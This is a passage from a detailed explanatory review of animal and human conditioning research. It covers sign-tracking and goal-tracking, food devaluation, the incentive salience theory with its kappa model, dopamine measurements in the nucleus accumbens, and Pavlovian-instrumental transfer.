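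Heavy exposure to a drug may also reduce the difference. Villaruel and Chaudhri mention an experiment in which rats took cocaine intermittently over a long period, and motivation for the drug rose similarly in both groups.

### When the food is no longer worth having

Many researchers have proposed that goal-trackers picture the upcoming food while sign-trackers respond to the lever itself. If so, devaluing the food should keep goal-trackers away from the tray but should not keep sign-trackers away from the lever.

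Morrison and colleagues tested this using illness. After training, they let rats drink sugar solution in their home cages and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. A control group got the drink and the injection a day apart. In a final taste test, the rats that had been sick after drinking refused most of the sugar solution, and many drank none. Between the illness and that test, the researchers returned the lever to the training cage for 20 trials without sugar solution. Any change in how the rats responded to it would have to come from combining two separate memories, that the lever led to sugar and that sugar had made them ill.

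The rats with the aversion visited the tray somewhat less than before, but pressed the lever more. Nearly all of this change came from the goal-trackers, while the sign-trackers kept pressing the lever as before. The more strongly a rat had goal-tracked in training, the more the illness changed its behaviour. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the goal-trackers may have pressed the lever more to compensate for visiting the tray less.

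The sign-trackers did not visit the tray less either. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the tray had itself become an attractive cue for these rats. Where an animal goes is therefore an unreliable sign of what controls its behaviour. But the experiment had only 12 sign-trackers with the aversion and 12 without, so it could have missed a modest drop in their interest in the lever.

Sign-tracking and goal-tracking also differ during extinction, when food no longer follows the cue. Morrison and colleagues cite two studies in which sign-tracking faded much more slowly than goal-tracking.

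Later work complicates this account. Keefer and colleagues expected goal-trackers to become inflexible as they shifted to approaching the lever. To test the same rats repeatedly, they made them full rather than ill, as in the experiment with mice and flavoured drinks. The rats could eat the pellets for an hour before one test and ordinary chow for an hour before another. In each test, the lever came out ten times without food.

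After five sessions of training, the results matched Morrison's. Goal-trackers approached less when they were full of pellets, but sign-trackers did not adjust. After 17 sessions, the goal-trackers still adjusted even though they now spent much more time at the lever, and there were signs that they approached the lever itself less when full of pellets. Unexpectedly, the sign-trackers now also went to the lever less when they were full of pellets.

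Keefer and colleagues then trained 38 new rats for 17 sessions and devalued the pellets with illness in the home cage. This time the sign-trackers carried on as before, though they refused the pellets as firmly as the other rats did. They think the results differed because being full directly lowers the pellets' worth to a rat, whereas a rat that was ill days earlier in a different cage has to infer that the lever signals the food that made it sick. The second experiment also compared separate groups of rats, while the first compared each rat with itself, which is usually a more sensitive test.

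Results from other laboratories do not fit neatly into this explanation. Keefer and colleagues discuss experiments by teams led by Nasser, Patitucci and Derman. These are described below, along with experiments by Keefer and colleagues and by Morrison.

| Experiment | How the food lost its worth | Training sessions | Did sign-trackers go to the lever less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Illness | 7 or 15 | No |
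| Nasser's team | Illness | Fewer than 10 | No |
| Keefer and colleagues, first test | Eating to fullness | 5 | No |
| Keefer and colleagues, second test | Eating to fullness | 17 | Yes |
| Keefer and colleagues, new rats | Illness | 17 | No |
| Patitucci's team | Eating to fullness | More than 10 | No |
| Derman's team (2018) | Illness | More than 10 | Yes |

Patitucci's sign-trackers stayed inflexible when they were full despite long training, and Derman's adjusted even though the experiment used illness, so some other detail of the experiments must matter as well. It may be how much the training forces an animal to keep track of particular foods. Morrison and colleagues mention a 1982 experiment by Cleland and Davey with two levers and two rewards, in which the experimenters repeatedly switched which lever signalled which reward. The rats pressed less for a devalued reward, perhaps because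 they had needed to remember which reward each lever currently signalled.

Brain recordings also show that devaluation can change the response to a cue. Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens*, recorded from 11 rats in a brain region involved in seeking reward. To devalue the food, they let some of the rats eat pellets in the test cage and then gave them an injection that made them ill, usually repeating this four or five times, until the rats refused to eat. When the cue returned without food, neurons that normally fire when it appears responded much more weakly from the first few trials. Neurons that the cue normally silences were unaffected. These rats had less to infer than Keefer's because they became ill after eating in the test cage itself, although the cage may also have become unpleasant. A weaker response in these neurons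 does not by itself show that a sign-tracker would leave the lever alone.

The results are most consistent for goal-trackers. They adjusted to the food's new worth in the experiments by Morrison, Nasser, Patitucci and Keefer, whichever method the experimenters used, and in Keefer's they did so even after moving towards the lever. Sign-trackers can also adjust, but they often fail to, especially early in training or when they have to work out the change for themselves. Indifference to the food's current worth is therefore common in sign-tracking but not part of its definition.

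### Looking instead of approaching

Adults in a laboratory rarely approach a reward signal and touch it. In *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, a survey of research methods, Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may be partly because people have learned not to touch things that belong to others. Most experimenters therefore measure where people look. The survey found 48 relevant studies, but their tasks varied so much, and they used the term "sign-tracking" so loosely, that they supported only the general conclusion that both behaviours seem to exist in people. The survey did not grade the quality of the studies.

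The human tests most like the rat test show a cue in one part of a screen and the reward in another, and compare how long people look at each place. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) tracked the gaze of 129 men in this way and also recorded their pupils and brain activity. They detected a prediction-error signal in the brains of men who looked towards the cue, but not in men who looked towards the reward's location. This resembles the dopamine differences between sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats, and suggests that where people look reflects more than curiosity.

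Evidence that gaze predicts other behaviour is weaker. Najberg, Tapparel and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-tracking bias is associated with the inhibition of motor response*, showed people five abstract patterns, each signalling a gain or loss of up to two Swiss francs. A pattern appeared on one side of the screen for three seconds, then the amount appeared on the other. The researchers measured how much more a person looked at the pattern, relative to the place where the money would appear, as the pattern's value rose. The 49 people in the analysis also took a test in which they had to press a button for some pictures of sugary drinks and hold back for others.

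People with a stronger bias towards valuable patterns had different brain activity from other participants about a third of a second after a picture that required them to hold back from pressing. But the strength of the bias had almost exactly zero correlation with how many errors they made or how fast they pressed. The researchers point out that the task was easy for these young adults, who made errors on only about 5% of the trials where they had to hold back, so any difference in self-control would have been hard to detect.

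Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between sign-tracking and drinking in *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*. In their task, 159 volunteers saw a patterned rectangle for three seconds, then a picture of a coin usually appeared on a second rectangle elsewhere on the screen. The coins earned points towards badges. The researchers used people's gaze to sort them into sign-trackers (14%), intermediates (29%) and goal-trackers (57%), then showed them pictures of alcohol beside similar pictures without it.

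Sign-trackers were slightly more likely than intermediates to look first at the alcohol, but did not differ reliably from goal-trackers. The three groups also did not differ reliably in how much they drank, although an earlier study by the same laboratory had found that sign-trackers drank more. People who drank more looked at the alcohol pictures for longer, but this was not detectably related to sign-tracking. The researchers suspect that imaginary coins were too weak a reward. The study also had so few sign-trackers that it could easily have missed a small difference in drinking. Its results give the addiction theory little support, but they don't refute it.

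In a separate version with 138 people, the same researchers replaced the patterned rectangle with a picture of a lever that moved when people looked at it. The results were inconclusive. The researchers worried that people would assume the lever was there to be operated and think that moving it earned the coins, which would turn a Pavlovian task into an instrumental one.

Another task is closer to the omission schedules that pigeons faced. Le Pelley and colleagues describe an experiment in which people earn money by looking quickly at a diamond among several circles. One circle is coloured, and its colour shows whether ten cents or one cent is at stake. Looking at the coloured circle cancels the money for that trial, so people earn the most by ignoring it. They still look at it, and they do so more often when it signals ten cents, so they lose more of the larger rewards. The effect can last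 for a while after the rewards stop.

This kind of distraction also predicted behaviour outside the laboratory in a study of 683 people who tried to give up alcohol for a month. Those whose attention was more easily captured by the high-reward colour were less likely to last the month. Other studies have found this capture of attention to be stronger in people being treated for opioid addiction and in people with more severe drinking problems.

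Le Pelley and colleagues argue that the effect could be a human counterpart of sign-tracking. As in sign-tracking, the cue attracts people even when responding to it means losing the reward. But people earn the money by acting, whereas a rat gets its pellet regardless of what it does. A glance also takes much less time and effort than crossing a cage, and it gathers information, which gnawing a lever does not. People may look at a cue because it signals what is coming, without wanting the cue itself.

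Devaluation could help separate the two, and there is a little human evidence of this kind. Keefer and colleagues cite a study by De Tommaso and others in which people who had eaten their fill adjusted their goal-tracking but not their sign-tracking. This matches the usual result in rats after brief training, which makes the comparison between gaze and lever approach more credible than a shared name would. It does not yet show that people who keep looking at a cue would also work to make it appear, as sign-tracking rats do.

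## Incentive salience: the proposal that cues become wanted in themselves

Temporal-difference learning can give a lever a value, but it does not explain why a rat would cross the cage to bite it. One explanation is that the rat comes to want the lever itself. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed this in 1993 as part of a theory of drug addiction, and they used the term "incentive salience" for the property that the cue acquires. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) compares it to a magnet that grabs the animal's attention and pulls the animal towards both the cue and the reward.

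### Wanting without expecting, enjoying or deciding

Wanting in this sense is different from predicting. A hungry person and a full one can both tell from the smell of a bakery that there is bread inside, but the smell attracts the hungry person more.

Incentive salience is also different from pleasure. Researchers in this field call incentive salience "wanting" and the pleasure of the reward itself "liking". They measure liking by filming rats' faces, because rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste and gape after a disgusting one.

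Finally, "wanting" can conflict with what a person has decided they want. Someone with an addiction may expect little pleasure from a drug, believe it is not worth taking and intend to stay off it, yet feel a surge of wanting when they see a cue. Robinson and Berridge propose that heavy drug use leaves the brain's dopamine system over-responsive, which can increase wanting for years without increasing liking.

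Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that separated prediction, wanting and liking in time. Rats learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. The first cue was the earliest predictor of the sugar, so a fully trained temporal-difference learner would have its prediction error there. The rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue, which came closest to the sugar. The sugar itself provided the pleasure.

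The researchers then gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system. A month later, they recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that relays signals from the brain's reward circuits. Both the earlier doses and a fresh dose on the day of the test shifted the neurons' activity towards the second cue, and the two effects added together. The drug therefore seemed to amplify wanting rather than prediction or pleasure. This interpretation assumes that firing at the second cue reflects wanting, which the nose-poking supports but does not prove.

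### Putting the body's state into the equation

An earlier model by McClure, Daw and Montague equated incentive salience with the value, V, that temporal-difference learning stores for a cue, so wanting could change only as fast as the animal relearned that value. But hunger and drugs can change a cue's attraction at once, so Zhang and colleagues added a number, κ (kappa), for the animal's state when it meets the cue. κ is 1 if the state is the same as in training, greater than 1 if appetite is stronger, and less than 1 if it is weaker.

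For a cue that comes just before a reward, with nothing further to follow, the model has two versions:

incentive value = κ × V

incentive value = V + log κ

The first is for changes in how strongly an animal wants something, and the second is for changes that can turn a bad thing into a good one, or the reverse. For example, suppose a rat has learned to value a lever at −1.3 because a disgustingly salty fluid follows it, and the rat then becomes short of sodium, which makes κ larger. The table uses natural logarithms.

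| κ | Learned value | κ × V | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −5.2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −1.3 | −6.5 | 0.31 |

Multiplying the lever's negative value by κ makes the lever more repulsive as the need for salt grows, when it should become less so. Adding the logarithm of κ instead makes the lever attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7. Multiplying by a negative κ would also turn a bad value into a good one, but it would reverse the animal's preferences, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the most attractive. Adding the logarithm preserves their order because it changes all three values by the same amount.

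When rewards are spread over time, κ changes only the reward that is about to arrive, and later rewards count at their ordinary discounted value:

incentive value = κr + γV(next)

The model therefore predicts that amphetamine will affect the second cue more than the first. If the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and κ rises from 1 to 2, the second cue's value rises from 1 to 2. The first cue's value stays at 0.9 because no sugar comes directly after it.

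Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of sodium can make a salt cue more attractive without affecting a sugar cue. The shortage doesn't change the salt cue's learned value, and the old attraction or repulsion can return when the body recovers. But the model gives no independent way to measure κ, and researchers choose the version of the equation that suits the case. The model therefore describes changes in wanting better than it predicts their size.

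### From disgust to attraction without another taste

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they normally never experience a sodium shortage. Researchers can therefore use salt to test whether a cue becomes attractive before the animal can relearn the cue's value. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran this test on 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted each rat with a tube that delivered fluid straight into its mouth. One lever, which had its own sound, was followed by a squirt of fluid three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing.

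The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and mostly ignored the third lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall while it was out. After pairing the salt lever with the fluid at least 50 times, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day, they presented the levers without any fluid.

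The first time the salt lever appeared after the injections, the rats approached it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although they had always found the fluid disgusting and had not tasted it since the injections. They were about as attracted to the sugar lever as before and still showed almost no interest in the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active or more interested in levers generally.

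The researchers let the rats taste the salty fluid again only after this test. The rats now showed about 40 times as many signs of liking it as on any previous day, but tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. After the rats had had free access to salt for five days, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very salty fluid during that time.

Three quarters of the rats had earlier taken a standard sign-tracking test with food pellets. The salt lever became attractive to both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, so goal-trackers can also come to want a cue. The fluid went into the rats' mouths, so goal-trackers had no food tray to wait at, and this may have made the lever a more likely target. With so few rats, the experiment could also have missed a difference in how strongly the two groups wanted the lever.

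Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found a similar change in the brain, using one tone as a cue for salt and another for sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum at first fired strongly only to the sugar tone, but once the rats lacked sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone. A rat cannot walk up to a tone that fills the cage, so this firing was not just a result of approaching the cue.

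### What the salt lever rules out

The results are strong evidence against the idea that a single stored value controls a cue's attraction. A model-free learner would still have stored a negative value for the salt lever when it reappeared, because nothing had happened to change it. If rats learned this way, they would have kept away from the lever until they had tasted the fluid in their new state, and only then gradually started to approach it.

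The experiment does not rule out model-based learning. A rat may have learned that the lever leads to a salty taste, not just to something bad. It could then use its current need for salt to work out that the taste is now worth having. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, take this view. They argue that the rats must have remembered which taste went with which lever, since only the salt lever became more attractive. They add that the κ model describes the change in a cue's value but not how the brain produces it.

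An ordinary model-based learner would also have trouble, because it usually relies on what an outcome was worth in the past, and these rats had only unpleasant memories of the salty fluid. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that lacked sodium for the first time did not act to earn salt until they had tasted it in that state. In another experiment, such rats did press a lever paired with salt more often, but the lever could also have attracted them as a cue. Cues may suddenly become attractive because they bring to mind something like the taste itself, which the brain judges as it would judge real salt. That would not require much planning, and rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they need sodium.

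The difference between cues and actions may have a simpler cause. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. If so, a rat that realises salt is now valuable, but is unsure how valuable, might fall back on its old habits until it has tasted some. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open.

Salt may also be a special case. Wild animals run short of sodium, so evolution may have given rats a ready-made link between needing sodium and wanting a salty taste. Rats may not be able to revalue cues for other rewards this way, and Dayan and Berridge leave open how many rewards such revaluation covers.

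The same paper suggests why sign-tracking often survives devaluation. After long training, the lever may lead an animal to expect tasty food in general rather than a particular pellet, so making that pellet unappealing would have little effect on the animal's response to the lever. The paper also suggests that hunger or fullness changes a cue's attraction more directly than a learned association with illness does. This fits Keefer and colleagues' finding that, after long training, sign-trackers adjusted when they were full but not when the food had made them ill. The idea that expectations become more general fits less well, because their sign-trackers were more sensitive to fullness after 17 sessions than after five.

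### Where dopamine moves during learning

Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine carries a prediction error, which teaches an animal what a cue predicts. In the theory of incentive salience, dopamine makes the cue attractive. These ideas are hard to separate when a cue becomes more predictive and more attractive at the same time. Flagel, Clark and colleagues separated them by comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011).

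The experiment compared two selectively bred lines of rats, one more active than the other in an unfamiliar place. The more active line reliably sign-tracked and the less active line reliably goal-tracked, and both learned at the same rate. In the nose-poke test of conditioned reinforcement, both lines worked harder to make the lever appear than control rats that had experienced the lever and food at unrelated times. The lever was therefore rewarding to the goal-trackers too, though the effect was larger in the sign-tracking line.

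The researchers then implanted fine carbon electrodes in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in seeking reward, and measured dopamine ten times a second over six days of training. In the five sign-trackers, the lever triggered more and more dopamine and the pellet less and less, which is the shift from reward to cue that temporal-difference learning predicts. In the five goal-trackers, the pellet kept triggering dopamine throughout training, and the response to the lever did not reliably grow. Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers among ordinary rats showed the same two patterns, and the difference persisted in those given four extra sessions.

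If dopamine in this region carried the prediction error for all learning about cues, the goal-trackers' dopamine response to the pellet should have shrunk too. They visited the tray when the lever appeared, so they expected the pellet.

To test whether rats need dopamine to learn each response, researchers gave some rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both sign-tracking and goal-tracking, but the rats may have learned the responses and just been less able to perform them. For the eighth session, every rat got saline instead. The 16 treated goal-trackers immediately performed about as well as untreated ones, so they had learned despite the drug. The 22 treated sign-trackers still did not approach the lever.

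The result shows that these goal-trackers could learn their response without normal dopamine signalling, while the sign-trackers could not. But the drug experiment used only the specially bred lines, which also differ in impulsiveness and in sensitivity to drugs that act on dopamine. Those differences might have affected how well each line learned under the drug. Blocking dopamine also did not make the sign-trackers start goal-tracking.

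In *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) describe a later experiment that supports the link between dopamine and sign-tracking in ordinary rats. After the rats had finished training, the experimenters injected flupenthixol directly into the core of the nucleus accumbens. The drug reduced sign-tracking, more so at higher doses, but had almost no effect on goal-tracking. It therefore selectively affected performance as well as learning.

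### Incentive salience, prediction error or a mixture

Flagel's results fit the theory of incentive salience well, because the dopamine response shifted to the lever only in the rats that found it most attractive. But prediction error explains why the response to the pellet also declines with training, which incentive salience alone does not. The sign-trackers' dopamine could therefore be a prediction error signal that also makes the lever attractive, in which case the two theories would describe different effects of the same signal.

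A prediction error based on a single stored value does not easily explain the effects of sudden changes in an animal's needs. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in rats that had learned that cues signalled food. After the rats had eaten their fill, the cues triggered less dopamine, even though they had not been paired with food again. This happened whether or not the rats had filled up on the food that the cue signalled, so a general loss of hunger may have reduced the signal, much as a lower κ would.

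*Reward Bases*, which presents another model of learning, discusses an experiment in which dopamine fell more selectively. On the first trial, a lever that signalled a devalued food triggered less dopamine than a lever for a food the rat still wanted. The model explains this by storing a separate value for each type of reward and weighting it by the animal's current need. It still uses stored values and prediction errors, but without the assumption that a cue has only one value. The same approach could in principle explain the salt lever, if the rat had stored how much salt to expect and the need for sodium then changed the weight on salt from negative to positive.

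Lesaint, Flagel, Terry Robinson and colleagues combined two learning systems in one model. The model-based system learns that food will arrive at the tray and favours waiting there. The model-free system stores a separate value for each object, such as the lever or the tray, instead of one value for the whole situation. A weight sets how much each system contributes to the rat's choice. The combined model produces sign-tracking when the model-free system has more weight and goal-tracking when the model-based system does.

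The model needs separate values for objects to produce sign-tracking. Lesaint and colleagues also combined a model-based system with an ordinary model-free one, but this could not produce sign-tracking. With enough training, both systems reach the same values and favour the tray, so changing the balance between them makes no difference.

Separate values also explain the goal-trackers' dopamine. The lever is present only when food is coming, so it can learn to predict the pellet fully. The tray is always there, and a rat that checks it between trials usually finds it empty. If the tray is worth 0.8 just after a pellet and loses half its value at each empty visit, it will be worth 0.2 after two visits. A pellet worth 1 then produces a prediction error of 0.8, even in a well-trained rat. Goal-trackers pay most attention to the tray, so in the model the pellet continues to surprise them.

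This leads to a prediction that neither of the other two theories obviously makes. With less time between trials, rats would have fewer chances to find the tray empty, so goal-trackers should release less dopamine when the pellet arrives, and rats in general should goal-track more. Taking the tray away between trials should eliminate the dopamine response to the pellet.

The model also reproduces the results of the flupenthixol experiment, because its object values depend on prediction errors and its model-based system does not. But the researchers set the model's parameters separately for sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates, which makes a good fit easier. The model also wrongly predicts that injecting flupenthixol into the nucleus accumbens will increase goal-tracking.

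The salt experiment is a bigger problem for this model. Its object values are stored, so the salt lever would have kept its negative value until the rat tasted salt again. The model-based system could allow for the rat's new need, but in this model it directs the animal to where food arrives. The salt-deprived rats approached the lever because of this new need, so sign-tracking cannot always be the model-free part of the mixture.

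### Recent evidence on dopamine and other transmitters

A study of adolescent rats, which tend to goal-track more than adults do, also found a link between dopamine and attraction to cues. In *A Distinct Adolescent Profile for Activity and Dopamine Release*, Herring, Hafenbreidel and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens with a fluorescent sensor in 15 adolescent rats, and tested eight of them again as adults. The lever triggered the most dopamine in the four sign-trackers and the least in the five goal-trackers. The size of the response correlated with how much a rat pressed the lever, accounting for about 16% of the variation, but not reliably with how often it visited the tray.

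The sign-trackers already had a larger response to the lever on the first day of training. Some of the difference may therefore exist before a rat has learned much about what the lever predicts, which would be hard to explain with prediction error alone. But the groups were very small, and the first-day measurement covered a whole session in which the lever repeatedly came before food. The researchers also often lost the signal when rats put their heads into the tray to eat, and they could not test whether dopamine moved from the pellet to the lever, which was the most important part of Flagel's result.

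Rats may also differ in how strongly they respond to dopamine. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, gave male rats a drug that activates one type of dopamine receptor, D2, and measured how much it made them move. They then trained the rats with a lever and food. The 23 rats that had responded more to the drug touched the lever more than the other 24 did, but both groups visited the food cup about equally often. In a smaller group that also received a drug for D1 receptors, the six rats most sensitive to both drugs had the highest sign-tracking scores.

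The D2 test came before the lever training, so sign-tracking cannot have caused the difference in sensitivity. But the more sensitive rats also moved more after an injection of plain saline, and a generally active rat might touch a lever more for other reasons. The D1 test came after the training and a dose of cocaine, either of which could have changed the rats' response.

Dopamine acts alongside other chemical signals in the brain, and *Beyond dopamine* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on them. Some of these signals seem to affect sign-tracking through dopamine. For example, blocking cannabinoid receptors in the midbrain area that supplies the nucleus accumbens with dopamine makes sign-trackers touch the lever less and reduces the dopamine that the cue triggers.

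Acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in attention, has a more complicated role. Blocking one type of acetylcholine receptor reduced sign-tracking and increased goal-tracking, while blocking another reduced lever contacts without changing visits to the tray. But limiting the supply of acetylcholine in goal-tracking rats shifted them towards sign-tracking. In another experiment, suppressing some of the neurons that release acetylcholine made goal-trackers worse at a test of sustained attention but did not affect sign-trackers. Goal-tracking may therefore depend on a form of attentional control as well as a weaker attraction to the lever. The few studies of serotonin show no consistent shift towards either response.

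The search for chemical differences that exist before training has produced only tentative results. Ramos, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a neurochemical signature of the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, measured 22 substances in a part of the thalamus that connects with the nucleus accumbens. Rats that later became sign-trackers had more glucose there before training. Glucose accounted for about 18% of the variation in later sign-tracking scores, but this link was not statistically significant after correction for the number of substances tested. Dopamine levels in that region did not differ between the groups, but this is weak evidence about the nucleus accumbens, where earlier studies had found the difference.

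The recent work strengthens the case that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens helps make cues attractive. It provides weaker evidence about how the brain calculates that attraction, because none of these studies changed what the animals needed and then measured dopamine when they next saw the cue. A mixture of learning systems currently explains the most, and can include prediction errors that gradually build up a cue's value, a separate route to goal-tracking that does not need normal dopamine signalling, and an adjustment for the animal's present state. No model described here yet combines all three.

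## General transfer: cues that energize unrelated reward-seeking

Sign-tracking rats direct their behaviour at the cue, but a cue can also change what an animal is doing elsewhere. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and, separately, that a tone comes before free food, it often presses faster when the tone plays, even though the tone and pressing were never paired. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-instrumental transfer.

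The first transfer experiments date from the 1940s, according to the review *Appetitive Pavlovian-instrumental Transfer* (Cartoni, Balleine and Baldassarre, 2016). The psychologist William Estes published early examples in 1943 and 1948. The title of the 1948 paper refers to a "subsequently established operant response", which means that the animals learned about the cue before they learned the action. The food that followed the cue could not have strengthened an action they had not yet learned.

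In 1967, Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon built a broader theory on such results. They proposed that a Pavlovian cue puts the animal into a motivational state, which changes how vigorously it performs instrumental actions. Researchers still make this assumption when they use the increase in pressing to measure how motivating the cue is.

### The three phases and their controls

*Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi and colleagues, 2022) reports a typical version of the design. In the first phase, hungry rats heard a two-minute sound six times a day for eight days. While it played, one kind of pellet dropped into the food tray at random, about every 30 seconds on average.

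In the second phase, the rats spent eight days learning to press a lever for a different kind of pellet, and the sound was not played. By the end, a press earned a pellet only about once a minute. The rats then heard a second sound without food, and had a ten-minute session in which pressing the lever earned nothing.

In the third phase, the test, the lever was available but no food came, and each sound played four times. The researchers compared pressing during each sound with pressing in the two minutes before it.

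Keeping the sound out of lever training prevents the rats from learning that pressing produces food when the sound is on. *Anything You Can Do, You Can Do Better*, an article on how incentives improve performance, distinguishes transfer from the effect of telling people that they will now be rewarded for doing well, which gives them a good reason to try harder. The sound in a transfer experiment gives the rats no such reason, because food followed it whatever they did.

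Because food is withheld during the test, no pellet can reward a press made during the sound. But a cue can increase pressing even when the food it predicts arrives during the test, as in work by Peter Lovibond cited in *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* (Ge and Balleine, 2022).

The experimenter also decides when the sounds play, which distinguishes transfer from conditioned reinforcement. Pressing does not produce the sounds, so they cannot be rewarding the presses.

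The second sound tests whether any noise would make a rat more active. But a rat that hears it too often without food may learn that it means no food is coming and press less while it plays, which would exaggerate the effect of the food cue. Some experimenters instead use a second group of animals that get the cue and the food at unrelated times.

Using two kinds of pellet rules out the possibility that the sound increases pressing by bringing to mind the particular food that the lever earns. An increase across different foods is *general transfer*, in which a cue for one reward increases actions that earn other rewards. Researchers often describe it as a kind of arousal, but it depends on the cue having predicted a reward. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Campese and Laurent (2023) limit the definition to energizing actions whose outcomes belong to the same broad class as the cue's,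 such as things the animal wants.

### General and specific transfer in numbers

In *specific transfer*, a cue makes an animal favour the action that earns the reward the cue predicts. General and specific transfer can occur together, and a made-up example shows how to separate them. A rat has one lever that earns pellets and another that earns sugar, and it presses each six times a minute when no cue is present. One cue predicts pellets, and another predicts a third food that neither lever earns.

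| Type of transfer | Pellet lever during the pellet cue | Sugar lever during the pellet cue | Each lever during the third-food cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| General only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Specific only | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 14 | 10 | 10 |

An experimenter who recorded only the pellet lever during the pellet cue would see 10 presses a minute whether transfer was general or specific. The cue for the third food gives the clearest test of general transfer, because neither lever earns that food. Pressing on the sugar lever during the pellet cue is a less reliable test, because the cue can also draw a rat away from that lever, which could hide a general increase.

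Many experiments have only one lever and use the same food throughout, yet researchers often call the result general transfer. Ge and Balleine defend this because the cue usually increases lever pressing about as much whether the foods match or not. Still, such an experiment cannot show how much of the increase is general. Both behavioural and brain evidence support the distinction between general and specific transfer. Corbit and Balleine (2005) found in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions* that damage to two different parts of the amygdala disrupts the two effects separately.

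### Full rats stop responding

General transfer depends strongly on hunger. Lingawi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Laura Corbit, Bernard Balleine and others in which hungry rats showed both general and specific transfer. Rats that had eaten their fill showed no general transfer and much weaker specific transfer.

Lingawi's team tested whether general transfer disappears only when rats are full of the food that the cue predicts. They split 24 rats into three equal groups. One group took the test hungry, one first spent an hour eating the predicted food, and one spent the hour eating a food that had not been used in training. Only the hungry rats pressed more during the cue than during the control sound. Filling up on either food therefore abolished general transfer, even though the rats could tell the foods apart.

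The full rats pressed much less even in silence, and with only eight rats in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect. But these rats still visited the food tray more during the cue than during the control sound. They evidently remembered that the cue meant food, but expecting food was not enough to make them press more.

A 2004 experiment by Peter Holland seems to conflict with this result. He used illness to devalue the food that a cue predicted, and general transfer persisted. Lingawi and colleagues suggest that illness may have been a weaker treatment, since it had little effect on how much Holland's rats pressed without the cue. The results are also consistent if general transfer depends on hunger rather than on the appeal of one particular food, because a rat with an aversion to one kind of pellet is still hungry.

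A cue learned in one state of need can also increase reward-seeking in another. Ge and Balleine cite experiments in which thirsty rats learned that a cue predicted liquid food. When the rats were later hungry, the cue increased their pressing. A cue for salty liquid had a similar effect on rats that were later short of sodium.

### Dopamine and the pull of the cue

Aitken, Greenfield and Wassum (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens core dopamine signaling tracks the need-based motivational value*, measured how hunger changes the brain's response to a cue. Eight rats learned that one sound predicted sugar solution and another predicted pellets, then learned to press a lever for a grape-flavoured drink. The researchers tested them after 18 hours without food and again after only three.

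When the rats were hungry, both cues triggered dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens. Only the sugar cue made them press more, and the rats whose dopamine rose most in response to it also increased their pressing the most. When the rats were full, the cues triggered less dopamine and the rats pressed less. They had never eaten these foods while full, so, as with the salt lever, a single stored value for each cue would not explain the change.

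The pellet cue triggered dopamine without increasing pressing, which is a reason not to equate dopamine with transfer. The sugar cue may have worked better because sugar solution resembles the grape drink. Other rats could tell the two drinks apart, but the sugar cue's effect may still not have been entirely general.

Experiments that alter dopamine directly provide stronger evidence that it matters. Ge and Balleine cite a 2000 experiment in which Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens of rats. The rats had one lever that earned sugar pellets and another that earned nothing. Before the test, a light on the sugar lever had come on 50 times for 30 seconds, followed each time by three free sugar pellets. In the test, the light came on at set times and pressing earned nothing.

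The light increased pressing on the sugar lever, and amphetamine made the effect much larger. At the most effective doses, rats pressed nearly four times as fast during the light as without the light. The drug did not make the rats press the useless lever more during the light. In a control group that had received the light and sugar at unrelated times, the light did not change the drug's effect.

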